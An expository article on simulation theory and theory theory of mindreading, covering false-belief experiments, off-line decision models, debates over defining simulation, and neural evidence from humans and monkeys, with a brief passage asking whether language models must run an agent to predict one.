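# Simulation theory of mind-reading and whether modeling an agent means running one

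## Two accounts of how people understand other minds

Simulation theory is the view in philosophy and psychology that people work out what someone else believes, wants or will do largely by using their own minds to stand in for the other person's. Its main rival, theory theory, is the view that they apply a body of knowledge about how minds work, most of which they could not put into words. A chess player guessing her opponent's next move might do either. She can imagine playing the opponent's pieces, facing the same threat, and see what move she would choose. Or she can draw on general knowledge of players, such as that weak players grab undefended pawns and players short of time tend to pick safe moves.

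Philosophers and psychologists use the term "mindreading" for the ability to work out what another agent believes, wants, feels or will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives an example. Steve wants a banana and believes that there are none left at home but some at the grocery store. Anyone who knows this can explain why he has just gone out, predict where he is heading and arrange to meet him there. Nearly everyone agrees that people do this constantly, but they disagree about what happens in the head of the person doing it. That dispute raises the further question of whether predicting an agent well requires something in the predictor that reasons and decides as the agent does, so that modeling an agent means, in some sense, running one.

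### The false-belief test

Mindreading in children is hard to test because most of what other people believe is true. A child who can say where her father will look for the milk may just be saying where the milk is. In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner avoided this problem by using a story about someone who is mistaken. A puppet boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a box and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to the cupboard. Children watching are asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. Davies (1994), in *The Mental Simulation Debate*, reports that five-year-olds choose the box, while children of three to four choose the cupboard.

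The best-known version is the Sally-Anne test, which Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith acted out with two dolls in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (1985). Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne takes the marble and hides it in her box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks where she will look for it. A child who points to the basket passes. The experimenter also asks two control questions, where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child has followed the story. The experimenters then repeated the scene with the marble ending up in the experimenter's pocket, to distinguish children who point to the marble's real location from those who just like pointing at the box.

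Every child answered the control questions correctly. The 27 typically developing children were about four and a half on average, and 23 of them passed both trials, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome. The 20 autistic children were almost twelve on average and had a higher mental age than the other groups, but 16 of them failed both trials, pointing to where the marble really was.

Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group cannot represent mental states, though four of the autistic children they tested passed the task. A simpler reading is that the task is hard for reasons that have little to do with minds, since the child must remember an outdated fact while ignoring the current one. Debbie Zaitchik devised a control for this in 1990, which the neuroscience news site The Transmitter describes in its article *1985 paper on the theory of mind*. Sally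 photographs the ball in its basket before Anne moves it, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. A photograph can go out of date just as a belief can, but it is not a mental state. A child who gets the photograph right and the belief wrong therefore has difficulty with minds in particular.

### Theory theory

Theory theorists explain a child's success on the test by what she has come to know. In *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, the philosophers Stich and Nichols say that all versions of this view share the idea that people predict and explain behavior using an internally stored body of information about psychological processes. Some of this information may be false. It would include laws such as this one: if S desires an outcome G, and believes that by doing A she will obtain G, then, other things being equal, S will decide to do A.

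Sally can take the place of S. She wants her marble. She saw it go into the basket and did not see it leave, so she believes that looking in the basket will get it back, by some further law linking what people see to what they believe. It then follows from the law about desire and belief that she will decide to look in the basket. The person making the prediction never has to want a marble or decide where to look for one.

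People don't consciously recite such laws while watching a puppet show. Theory theorists answer that the knowledge is tacit, like a speaker's knowledge of grammar. Speakers can tell at once that a sentence is badly formed without being able to state the rule it breaks. Alvin Goldman, one of the founders of simulation theory, objected in 1989 that philosophers who tried to write the laws down had produced weak results, which is strange if everyone applies them constantly. He also doubted that a four-year-old could represent such principles or acquire them. Davies points out that each of these objections would apply equally to tacit knowledge of grammar, where few people take them seriously. That seems right, but theory theorists still have to explain what it is to know a theory tacitly, beyond behaving as if one knew it.

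Theory theorists also disagree about where people's knowledge of minds comes from. Alison Gopnik, Henry Wellman and Andrew Meltzoff compare children to scientists. Children gather evidence about people, form hypotheses and revise them when they fail, using the same general learning ability as for everything else. Nativists such as Peter Carruthers and Alan Leslie think that a good part of the theory is innate and matures in a mental module that deals only with mental states. Leslie (1994) finds it puzzling that preschool children can learn about mental states at all, given that they pass the false-belief test by about age four.

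Evidence from infants would support the nativists if it were reliable. Some experiments that track where infants look seem to show them anticipating what a mistaken person will do, years before they can pass the spoken test. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reviews researchers' very different interpretations of these results. Some credit infants with an implicit grasp of belief as rich as an adult's. Others suspect that infants follow a behavioral rule that does not involve belief, such as "people go to where they last saw something".

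A large collaboration between laboratories has since tried an easier test. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025) examined whether people's eyes move differently depending on whether an agent knows where something is. The eye movements of 703 adults differed, but those of 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months did not, although toddlers in the pilot studies had looked ahead to where an agent's goal would take her. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) list the project among several large infant studies whose results were null or contrary to prediction, and they warn that larger samples do not settle what an infant's looking means. The toddlers may lack the ability, or the method may fail to detect it. Either way, nativists cannot rely much on infant looking for now.

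### Simulation theory

Simulation theory took its modern form in 1986, when Robert Gordon published "Folk Psychology as Simulation" and Jane Heal published "Replication and Functionalism". They worked independently, according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Goldman followed in 1989 with "Interpretation Psychologized". The idea is much older. David Hume and Adam Smith wrote about sympathy in similar terms, and in the mid-twentieth century philosophers were still arguing over whether history differs from physics in that historians must re-create the thinking of the people they study.

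On the simulationists' account, the chess player uses her own decision-making instead of laws about players. She imagines having the beliefs and aims that she takes her opponent to have. Her decision-making works on these pretend states much as it would on real ones, and produces a decision, such as to retreat the bishop. She doesn't make the move herself, because her decision-making is running off-line, with its output cut off from her own conduct. Instead, she attributes the decision to her opponent.

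In a passage that Davies quotes, Goldman explained when simulation can succeed without a theory. The simulator and the target must start from the same or relevantly similar states and go through the same or a relevantly similar process. They will then finish in matching states, and the simulator doesn't need to know how the process works. Goldman called this kind of simulation process-driven, as opposed to theory-driven.

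Much of simulation theory's appeal is its economy. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, asks why a brain should acquire, store and apply a general theory of systems like itself when it could use itself as a stand-in for them. Everyone needs decision-making machinery to live, and reusing it to predict others takes few extra resources. But the argument has force only if simulation predicts people about as well as they actually predict one another, which is an empirical question.

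The theory's founders disagree on the details. In Goldman's version, the simulator has to notice what pretend state she has arrived at, recognize it as a decision or a belief, and then ascribe it to the other person. Gordon thinks this is far too laborious. In his version, people start by assuming that everyone has access to the same facts, and make corrections only when someone's behavior doesn't fit. Goldman also worked with the neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese to connect the theory with mirror neurons, cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same.

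Simulationists argue that a three-year-old fails the false-belief test because she cannot yet imagine being someone who lacks a piece of knowledge that she has, and that by four or five her imagination has become flexible enough. Theory theorists argue that the child replaces a poorer theory of the mind with a better one, sometime between two and a half and four. Both accounts fit the basic result, so researchers looked for cases in which they would predict different results.

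Gopnik and Wellman reported that children who fail the false-belief test about another person also fail when asked what they themselves used to believe. They took this as evidence against simulation theory, which implies that knowing one's own mind should be easy. The psychologist Paul Harris replied that a past self is in the same position as another person, because the child has to set aside what she believes now to simulate either. Gopnik and Wellman also found that children who cannot report their own past beliefs can often report their own past desires. This is harder for simulationists to explain, because if the difficulty lies in setting aside one's present state, it is unclear why a belief should be so much harder to set aside than a desire. Davies surveyed this debate in the early 1990s and found nothing decisive for either side.

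### The airplane and the wind tunnel

*Folk Psychology* (Stich and Nichols, 1992), a critique of simulation theory, gives the standard picture of the contrast, a wind-tunnel analogy it credits to Arthur Ripstein. An engineer wants to know how a new airplane will behave at a certain speed. She can calculate the answer from the plane's specifications and an aerodynamics textbook, or she can build a model, put it in a wind tunnel and watch. The second method also needs a little theory, since she has to know which properties of the plane to copy, but she gets most of the answer by watching the model.

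Suppose an engineer has no wind tunnel and can only imagine testing a model plane. She can picture it pitching and rolling, but the picture can be no better than her knowledge of airplanes. Without such knowledge, Stich and Nichols remark, a correct prediction would be magic. Her imagined experiment is therefore a use of theory. Predicting a person is different because she has a working human mind of her own. If she can give it the other person's circumstances as input, she can run a real test in her head, with her own mind as the model.

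The comparison is inexact in two ways. An aeronautical engineer can state the laws she uses, but the knowledge that theory theorists attribute to people is mostly tacit. The engineer also has to build her model, whereas simulationists think the mindreader already is one.

### What counts as running another mind

"Simulation" soon came to cover so many things that Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, declared the word useless. People obviously do predict one another by putting themselves in the same situation, and Stich and Nichols readily accepted this. For example, if Stich wants to know what Nichols will believe after adding 123, 456 and 789, he can do the sum himself, get 1,368, and assume that Nichols will too, without pretending anything. But they doubted the more ambitious proposal that a person's decision-making also runs on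 beliefs and desires she does not have.

Philosophers also disagree about what counts as simulation. You could find out how a drug will affect somebody by taking it yourself. Stich and Nichols class this, like the sum, as a simulation in an actual situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Gordon co-wrote, says that it is not mental simulation at all. A definition would help, and philosophers have proposed several.

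On the simplest account of simulation, one mental state simulates another if it resembles it in significant respects, such as its content, how it feels, its role in the mind or the parts of the brain that produce it. Suppose Lisa is looking at a yellow banana, and Tom, in another room, pictures one. Tom's image resembles Lisa's experience, so the account correctly counts it as a simulation. But Lisa's experience resembles Tom's image just as much, and it would be absurd to say that she is simulating his image by looking at a banana. Goldman fixed this in 2006 by adding the condition that the simulating state must fulfil one of its functions in resembling the other. Mental images plausibly have the function of resembling visual experiences, but not the reverse.

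Susan Hurley showed that the mended definition still fails. The encyclopedia illustrates her point with Rosanna, an extraordinarily powerful reasoner who knows so much about vision that she can use that knowledge to produce an image of a banana. Her image resembles Lisa's experience and fulfils its function by resembling it. But Rosanna produced the image from a body of information, and theory theorists say that people predict one another in the same way. If Rosanna counts as simulating, the definition no longer separates simulation theory from theory theory.

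Hurley's remedy was to define simulation as reuse. A person uses a mental mechanism when it does its primary job and reuses it when it does another. Seeing uses the visual mechanism, and picturing things reuses it. One state simulates another if it comes from reusing the kind of mechanism whose ordinary use produced the other. Tom's image therefore counts as a simulation, but Rosanna's does not, because she produced hers by reasoning. Goldman answered with a counterexample. Suppose Tom pictures the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana. He is reusing the same kind of mechanism she is using, so by Hurley's definition he is simulating her experience, even though it has nothing to do with bridges.

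The usual solution is to require that a simulation of someone's mental state both resemble that state and come from reusing the kind of mechanism that produced it. This deals with Rosanna and the bridge, but it has odd results. If Napoleon pictured a red apple one night in 1815, his image was a simulation of every sight of a red apple that anyone has had before or since. Defenders accept this. They say they are defining a technical term, and that the definition implies nothing about mindreading. A mind could contain many simulations without using any of them to understand other people, so simulationists have to show separately that people do use them this way.

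Heal raised a deeper objection, based on a hypothetical brain with two decision-making mechanisms that follow the same principles. One works on real beliefs and desires, and the other only on imagined ones. A prediction from the second would involve no reuse, because that mechanism never makes the predictor's own decisions. Heal thinks it would still be simulation, and that the definition of simulation should not mention mechanisms. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft reply that one mechanism is a simpler hypothesis than two, and that people's imagined decisions seem to draw on their real beliefs and desires, which would be hard to explain if the two systems were isolated from each other. Their reply is a good reason to doubt that human brains have two such mechanisms, but it remains possible for a predictor to work from aims to a choice using a mechanism that doesn't make the predictor's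 own choices.

### Three ways of predicting an agent

Heal's case shows that the old contrast between theory and simulation is too coarse for asking whether a predictor runs the agent it predicts. One method is reuse, in which the predictor uses its own decision-making, as when the chess player picks a move from her opponent's seat. Another is a detached model, which predicts an agent without using the predictor's own decision-making. Gordon describes this detachment in his discussion of inverse planning, which is inferring people's goals by asking what would have led a planner to act as they did. A brain might do this by running its own planning system in reverse, or it might apply a theory of planning without using that system.

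Detached models differ in how much of the agent's thinking they reproduce. A step-by-step model works through the agent's reasoning or planning to reach its prediction, as the derivation about Sally did when it went from what she saw to what she believed to what she would decide. A shortcut predictor maps situations to likely behavior and skips the reasoning. The rule that people go to where they last saw something is a shortcut, and without referring to Sally's beliefs it predicts that she will go to the basket. Someone who has learned that a certain chess opponent always answers a check by moving the king has a shortcut for predicting that reply. Theory theory is compatible with both kinds of detached model, since the stored knowledge may consist of proper laws or, as Heal allows, a jumble of rules of thumb.

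All three methods give the right answer about Sally, so passing the test is little evidence of which one a child used. But reuse should mislead when the other person's mind works differently from the predictor's, a shortcut should fail in situations unlike those it came from, and a step-by-step model will be wrong wherever its account of people's reasoning is wrong. The methods also differ in what happens inside the predictor. Reuse runs a real decision process on pretend inputs, while a shortcut doesn't need to run one. The step-by-step model is harder to classify, and philosophers have argued about it from both sides. Daniel Dennett, for example, argued that simulation collapses into theory.

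Few leading figures now defend either theory in a pure form, and many researchers accept some hybrid. Currie and Ravenscroft, both simulationists, grant that some mindreading involves no simulation. For example, if you know that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, you can infer that he is happy. Heal limits simulation to thoughts that connect rationally, such as wanting sushi, believing that a certain restaurant will deliver it and deciding to call. She holds that people use theory to predict the effects of drugs. Nichols and Stich argue that people rely mainly on stored knowledge and supplement it with simulation. Researchers still disagree about which method people use for which predictions.

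People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, learns by predicting text that people wrote, and much of that text records people planning, arguing, lying and making mistakes. To continue a story about Sally, the model has to predict what Sally would do next. Some argue that a system able to play any character well must have a capable agent beneath the characters, as an actress needs intelligence to play a fool. Others think that detached models, or a vast stock of shortcuts, could be enough. The comparison with people is not straightforward, because a chess player could choose her own moves before she ever guessed at anyone else's. A language model starts by predicting other people's words, and it is not obvious what decision-making of its own it could reuse.

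## Predicting a choice with one's own decision-making

If simulationists are right, a chess player who predicts her opponent's move by working out what she would play in his position is using the machinery that picks her own moves. In 1992, Stich and Nichols, two critics of this idea, drew what became the standard diagram of how it might work. Goldman, who defends the idea, reprinted the diagram in several of his own publications, so the two sides agree about what they are disputing.

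### The off-line model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the process with Frank, who is standing outside Central Café. He wants a beer and believes that he can buy one there. His decision-making takes in this desire and belief and produces a decision to go in, and he goes in. His decision-making is running on-line, that is, performing its ordinary function.

Suppose a friend of Frank's, at home and not thirsty, wants to predict what he will do. She starts by producing a pretend desire for a beer and a pretend belief that she is outside a café that sells it, to match Frank's own states. She can then infer further pretend beliefs. If she knows that Frank has seen his boss through the window, she will form the pretend belief that going in means talking to the boss. Her decision-making uses all these pretend states and, unless the boss puts her off, produces a pretend decision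 to go in. A decision of this kind would move Frank's legs, but his friend's goes to the system she uses to predict and explain behavior, and she concludes that Frank will go in.

For her prediction to be right, her pretend desires have to match Frank's in strength as well as content, since he may want the beer more or less than he wants to avoid his boss. Her mind also has to discard the pretend beliefs and desires afterwards, so that she doesn't go on believing she is outside a café. But she doesn't need to know anything about how people make decisions, and critics chose to test this feature.

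People's ability to reason from suppositions does not show that they can also decide off-line. They might be able to reason from pretend beliefs without being able to make decisions from pretend desires. Frank's friend would then use simulation to work out what Frank believes, and a stored law about beliefs and desires to predict what Frank will do. Stich and Nichols consider this hybrid perfectly coherent.

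### From a pretend decision to a judgment about someone else

So far, Frank's friend has only made a pretend decision of her own. Goldman and Gordon disagree about how she gets from that decision to a belief about Frank.

Goldman's account has three stages, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a man named Tom, who believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching television. To work out what else Tom believes, you first imagine believing these two things, and your reasoning produces the imagined belief that Fido enjoys watching television. You then introspect, which for Goldman is something like perceiving. An inner mechanism takes the neural properties of your imagined state as input and classifies the state as a belief. Finally, you attribute the belief to Tom. Strictly speaking, only this judgment is mindreading, and the simulation is one of its causes.

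Gordon thinks that introspection is unnecessary. He starts from the philosopher Gareth Evans's observation that people find out what they believe by considering the world. If someone asks whether you believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, you think about whether Manchester is bigger. Gordon calls this the ascent routine and holds that it also works inside a simulation. In imagination you become Tom, so that "I" now refers to him. You ask whether Fido enjoys watching television, conclude that he does, and so attribute that belief to Tom.

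Gordon goes further and thinks that people usually don't need to form a judgment about Tom, because simulating him already represents his state of mind. Goldman and Heal, among others, object that being in a state is different from judging that someone else is in it.

Carruthers criticizes both accounts. If people understood others by first introspecting, he argues, there should be creatures that can introspect but cannot mindread, and people who have lost the ability to mindread but can still introspect. He finds neither. He also objects that Gordon's ascent routine has a narrow range. You can replace "Do I believe that it is raining?" with "Is it raining?", but you can't learn whether you fear rain or are merely wondering about it by asking a question about the weather. Carruthers includes decisions among the states that the routine leaves out, and Frank's friend has to attribute a decision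 to Frank.

On either account, though, her own decision-making produces the answer. Both are in trouble if people mispredict choices that they would make themselves.

### Lottery tickets and mugs

In 1975 Ellen Langer reported an experiment in which people agreed to buy a lottery ticket and later had a chance to sell it. Those who had chosen their ticket asked a significantly higher price than those who had not chosen theirs. This result is surprising because choosing a ticket does not improve its odds, and Stich and Nichols thought such surprising results could test the off-line model.

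Someone who predicts other people's choices from a theory will get a choice wrong if the theory leaves out one of its causes. If she runs her own decision-making instead, she should get it right, because whatever makes other people ask too much for a lottery ticket they chose themselves also affects her, whether or not she knows about it. Stich and Nichols said that simulated predictions should therefore be "cognitively impenetrable", meaning that neither ignorance nor false beliefs about psychology should affect them. If people mispredict how much others will ask for the ticket, they are probably using a theory.

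A simulation theorist could reply that the predictors were simulating with the wrong inputs, because someone who has only read a short description of the lottery may not imagine it as the buyers experienced it. To address this, Nichols and his colleagues used two videotapes in a 1996 follow-up experiment. Both showed a man setting a selling price for his ticket, and they were identical except that he chose the ticket in one and was given it in the other. Each viewer saw one tape and predicted his price. Those who saw him choose the ticket did not predict a higher price than those who saw him receive it.

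Kühberger, Perner and two colleagues raised a more basic doubt in 1995 about whether Langer's result can be replicated. If it can't, the viewers who predicted no difference made no mistake, and the videotapes are not evidence against simulation. Stich and Nichols granted that the question was important but, like Heal, went on arguing as if the effect were real.

They had a second case that does not depend on Langer. When experimenters give people a mug with their school's logo and offer to buy it back, the owners typically want more money for it than people who are simply choosing between the mug and cash. Psychologists call this the endowment effect. In 1995 Loewenstein and Adler let people examine such a mug, imagine that they owned it and name the lowest price at which they would sell it. Shortly afterwards they gave the same people an identical mug and offered to buy it back. People had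 systematically underestimated the price they would ask. It is hard to attribute this error to a difference between minds, since the predictor and the seller were the same person, or to poor information, since she had just examined the mug.

Heal persuaded Stich and Nichols that they had overstated their argument. She agreed that ignorance of psychology should not harm a simulation, but pointed out that false beliefs can affect one in several ways. Suppose someone is predicting whether a devout Catholic will take a job at a hospital that performs abortions. If the predictor wrongly thinks all devout Catholics expect to go to hell for working in such places, she will start from the wrong pretend beliefs. If she is furious because she thinks somebody has erased her computer files, her anger may distort her off-line decisions as much as her real ones. And if she has heard that one of the Catholic's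 friends expects him to accept, she may ignore a simulation that ends in a refusal.

So someone who predicts wrongly may still have been simulating. But Stich and Nichols knew of no serious suggestion of a stray belief or emotion that could have misled people about the tickets or the mugs, and Heal herself thought it unlikely that one had.

### Which mental processes can run on pretend inputs

Heal's own explanation relied on her claim that simulation applies only to thoughts that connect rationally. Frank's desire for a beer and his belief about where to get one give him a reason to go into the café, and anyone who imagines having them can see that reason. A drug may make someone sleepy or cheerful without giving him any reason to be, so imagining that you have taken it gives you nothing to reason from.

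She thought that non-rational influences also affected the ticket buyers and mug owners. Owning a mug does not make it a better mug. The owner's extra attachment is therefore not a response to some value the owner sees in the mug, and someone who only imagines owning it should not expect to feel that attachment.

Stich and Nichols object that Heal's notion of rationality can be adjusted to fit the results. She does not require people to meet the standards of logic and probability theory, because they often have to decide under pressure and rely on shortcuts. But she does not say how far they can fall short of those standards and still count as rational. Stich and Nichols illustrate the problem with an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1982. Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees share a limousine to the airport and arrive 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane's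 flight left on time, but Mr. Tees's was delayed and left five minutes before they arrived. When asked who would be more upset, 96 percent of people said Mr. Tees.

They are probably right, although neither man could have done anything about the traffic. It's hard to see why a near miss is a better reason to be upset than choosing a ticket is to value it more. The clearest difference is that people can predict the reaction to a near miss but not the reaction to choosing a ticket. If being predictable is what makes a reaction rational, Heal's explanation is empty.

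Stich and Nichols proposed keeping the restriction and dropping the appeal to rationality. In their version, some mental processes can run on pretend inputs and others run only on real ones, and experiments have to determine which are which. Real ownership might set off a process that imagined ownership does not, which would explain the mug results. The amended theory cannot be used to predict where people will go wrong, but neither can theory theory, whose defenders can always explain a mistake by saying that people's theory of the mind is incomplete.

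In 2005 the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe revived the case against simulation as the "argument from error". She argued that people make systematic mistakes about other minds that look like the results of a faulty theory, and that someone using her own mind as the model should not make them. Simulationists can reply, as before, that the predictor started from the wrong inputs or that the process in question does not run on pretend inputs. They can also point to egocentric errors, such as assuming that other people know what you know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts these in favor of simulation, since a simulator who fails to set her own states aside will attribute them to other people.

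But theory theorists can explain egocentric errors too. No theory could list everything another person believes, and Stich and Nichols suggest that people fill the gaps by assuming that others share their beliefs. A mistake is more informative if an experimenter caused it by changing how the predictor herself makes decisions.

### Biasing the predictor

Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth (2026), in *Deciding to simulate*, did this with gambles. Their participants repeatedly chose between a small sure gain and a chance of a larger one. One group saw mostly gambles that were likely to pay, and the other saw mostly gambles that were not. A middling gamble seems poor after a run of good ones and attractive after a run of bad ones. Both groups then faced the same middling gambles.

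In a control experiment, 266 people went on choosing for themselves. Those who had seen the bad gambles were somewhat more willing to take the middling ones, but the difference was small (p = 0.076) and soon faded. Another 266 people predicted an average person's choices. Those who had seen the bad gambles predicted more risk-taking, and this difference was clear (p < 0.001). In the last experiment, 199 people predicted the choices of two imaginary characters, one cautious and one fond of risk. The bias appeared in their predictions for the cautious character (p < 0.001) but not for the risk-lover (p = 0.50).

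Similarly, people's own willingness to gamble correlated with their predictions for the average person and the cautious person, with coefficients between 0.24 and 0.42, but hardly at all with their predictions for the risk-loving person.

Oddly, the bias was stronger in predictions than in people's own choices. A mathematical model of the decisions provides a possible explanation. The first stage changed how attractive the gambles seemed, but it also left people inclined to repeat the option they had chosen most often. These two effects opposed each other in people's own choices. The inclination to repeat carried over only weakly to predictions, so the change in attractiveness was easier to see there.

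Predictions about the risk-lover did not shift, which counts against one way a theory theorist might explain the result without reuse. On that explanation, the first stage changed how good the odds looked, and people then applied a rule such as "cautious people turn down poor odds". This should have shifted predictions about the risk-lover too, unless people ignored the odds when predicting him. The modeling suggests that they did not, since a version in which people ignored the particular gamble on offer never fitted best for any character.

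The experiment is therefore good evidence that people sometimes, but not always, predict a choice with their own way of valuing the options. Stuchlý and colleagues do not know why the risk-lover was different. The participants were on average more cautious than expected, but their greater similarity to the cautious character did not fully explain the result. They may have found the risk-lover harder to imagine being. The comparison is between groups, so it is also possible that only some participants were simulating.

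### Shared and separate signals in the brain

Stich and Nichols had suggested two other kinds of evidence in 1997. If one mechanism both makes a person's decisions and predicts other people's, damage that makes her own decisions bizarre should also spoil her predictions, and the same part of the brain should be active during both tasks. If theory theory is right, someone unable to make sensible choices might still be excellent at predicting what others will choose.

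Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Simulate Others’ Decisions*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to look for a mechanism shared by making choices and predicting someone else's. They analyzed scans of 36 people playing two versions of a game. In the first, players chose between two patterns, one of which was more likely to win points. They had to learn the probabilities but were shown how many points each pattern could win on that turn. In the second, they watched the choices and winnings of a computer program, which they believed was an earlier participant, and earned a fixed reward for each choice they predicted correctly.

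A simple model describes how people learn the first version. The value of pattern A is the probability that it will pay multiplied by the points on offer:

Q(A) = p(A) × R(A)

Suppose a player thinks pattern A has a 0.6 chance of yielding 40 points and pattern B a 0.4 chance of yielding 70. Their expected values are 24 and 28, so she will tend to choose B, although A is more likely to yield points. She then sees which pattern did. The reward prediction error is r − p(A), where p(A) is her estimate of A's chance and r is 1 if A yielded points and 0 if it didn't. If A did, the error is 0.4, and she adds a fraction of it to her estimate. With a learning rate of one quarter, p(A) rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

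To predict another player, she could run the same procedure on his winnings and see which pattern she would now choose in his place. She can also go beyond reusing her own procedure by learning from his choices. If she gave him a 40 percent chance of choosing A and he chooses it, he probably values A more than she supposed. Suzuki and colleagues call the gap between her prediction and his choice an action prediction error. A model that learned from both kinds of error fitted people's predictions better than a model that used only one, and it correctly predicted 93 percent of those predictions.

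Of the 36 people, 23 avoided risk in their own choices, but only three were risk-averse when predicting the program, which was neutral about risk. So people were not just predicting what they would have chosen themselves. In a separate experiment with 22 people, the predictions also followed a program that avoided risk.

In the scans, learning for oneself and simulating the other player involved some of the same brain areas and some different ones. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, tracked reward prediction errors when people played for themselves. It also tracked the simulated errors when they learned from the other player's winnings. Errors about the other player's choices were associated with activity in other areas, including some higher up in the prefrontal cortex. Even for rewards, the overlap was only partial, since the ventral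 striatum, deeper in the brain, tracked only people's own errors.

Later work supports the overlap in the ventromedial region. The 2026 review *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes a meta-analysis in which this region encoded reward prediction errors regardless of who received the reward. This is evidence that the brain reuses its process for valuing one's own options to value other people's, but it does not show that the same neurons are involved in both. A scan measures the combined activity of many neurons, so two separate groups close together could look like one mechanism.

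Recordings from single neurons can distinguish such groups. In *Primate Amygdala Neurons Simulate Decision Processes of Social Partners* (2019), Grabenhorst, Báez-Mendoza and colleagues recorded from 205 neurons in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, while two monkeys sat across a touch screen from each other and took turns choosing between objects. Each monkey had its own set of objects, some more likely than others to bring a reward. The experimenters later swapped the sets, so a monkey that had watched its partner already knew something about its new objects. The monkeys then needed fewer trials to choose the better object than when they had learned from scratch.

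Of the 205 neurons, 127 tracked the value of particular objects in much the same way whether the monkey had learned the value by choosing or by watching. A computer program trained to read the values of the partner's objects from these neurons could also read the monkey's own values after the exchange. Some neurons signaled the value of the partner's objects before the monkey had received any reward from them.

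Mostly different neurons predicted the monkey's own choices and its partner's. Thirty-one predicted only the partner's choice, 37 only the monkey's own, and nine predicted both, which is about the number expected by chance if the two roles were independent. The monkeys tried to act on only 0.3 percent of the partner's trials, so they were not confusing the partner's turn with their own.

Yet neural activity before a partner's choice resembled the activity before the monkey's own. It rose with one object's value and fell with the other's, as expected if the options were competing, and the signal was stronger when the choice was easier. In 22 neurons, activity first reflected value and then, before the partner moved, predicted the partner's choice. Grabenhorst and colleagues reproduced the main findings in a computer model in which one set of value neurons fed two decision circuits. Another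 set of neurons, which signaled whose turn it was, determined which circuit ran.

This is close to Heal's hypothetical brain with two decision-making mechanisms. The monkeys seem to reuse their own values but to predict the partner's choice with neurons that mostly aren't involved in making their own choices. Grabenhorst and colleagues call these simulation neurons, and in Heal's sense they are. But if simulation has to mean reuse, the second circuit is better described as a detached step-by-step model built on the same plan as the monkey's own decision-making. The second circuit is also a problem for the argument that a brain would be unlikely to devote resources to two such mechanisms. The recordings do not show that the monkeys depend on these neurons to predict their partners, because the experiment did not test predictions with the neurons disabled.

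Falcone, Cirillo and colleagues found a similar mixture in a game between monkeys and a human (*Neural activity in macaque medial frontal cortex represents others' choices*, 2017). Some frontal neurons changed what they encoded depending on who would choose next, and others predicted only the other player's choice. The researchers conclude that monkeys have ways of anticipating others beyond simulation.

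The closest human evidence concerns beliefs. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others’ beliefs in humans*, recorded from 212 neurons in the upper frontal lobe of 11 people as they listened to short stories. In one, you and Tom see a jar on a table. Tom leaves, and you move the jar to a cupboard, so Tom falsely believes it is still on the table. The activity of 49 neurons distinguished false beliefs like Tom's from true ones, and together they did so with 78 percent accuracy. When Tom instead watched the move through a window, their activity reflected that his belief was now true, so they were not just registering that the jar had moved.

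Jamali and colleagues then recorded another 112 neurons from four more people, who also judged whether their own beliefs were true or false. Nobody can knowingly hold a false belief, so they had to imagine having one. Thirty-one neurons distinguished their own false beliefs from true ones, but these were largely different from the neurons that did so for other people's beliefs. When the experimenters used the neurons that tracked other people's beliefs to predict whether a person's own belief was true or false, they were right 49 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

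This is clear evidence of separate coding but weaker evidence against simulation. In Goldman's account, the process ends in a judgment about Tom, which one would expect the brain to encode differently from a judgment about oneself, even if a simulation had produced it. The neurons may be encoding that judgment. A more direct test would check whether the neurons that are active while someone reasons her way to a belief of her own are also active while she works out what Tom would conclude.

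## Pretend play and acting

Frank's friend had to form pretend beliefs and desires before she could predict that he would go into the café. Pretend play seems to show that people can do this from about the age of two. A child pretending to be a cat meows, crawls and laps at an empty saucer. She may be using the cat's beliefs and desires as inputs to her own decision-making and acting on the result, in which case young children already have most of the machinery that simulation theory requires. Or she may be working out what a cat would do and then choosing to imitate it because she likes playing.

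### The banana and the telephone

In *Pretense and Representation*, Leslie (1987) asked how a child can think about a banana as if it were a telephone. He found it odd that this ability appears so early, between 18 and 24 months, when children are still learning what things are. An animal needs an accurate picture of its surroundings, yet children this young deliberately distort what they know.

A pretender knows how things really are. Someone who jumps up because she mistakenly thinks she sees a spider is acting as if there were one, but she isn't pretending. A child who pushes a toy car and makes engine noises may not be pretending either, since she may just have learned that people do this with toy cars. Leslie counted play as pretending only if the child made one object stand for another, gave something a property it lacked (such as a dirty face to a clean doll), or invented an object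 that wasn't there.

Leslie asked why pretending doesn't confuse a child. Suppose she has a mental symbol for cups, which she links to the sight of cups, and she pretends that a shell is a cup. If she did this by linking the symbol to the sight of shells as well, it would come to mean both cups and shells, and her concepts would get vaguer with every game. She would also lose the ability to play this game, because she would believe the shell was a cup. Leslie called this problem representational abuse. Watching other people pretend would cause a similar problem. If she took her mother's conversation with a banana at face value, she would learn something false about bananas or about her mother.

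Leslie proposed that the child's mind copies a representation and puts the copy in something like quotation marks. The original, "this is a banana", keeps its normal links to the world, so she still knows she can eat the banana. The copy is decoupled, meaning cut off from those links, so she can change it to "this is a telephone" without changing what she believes.

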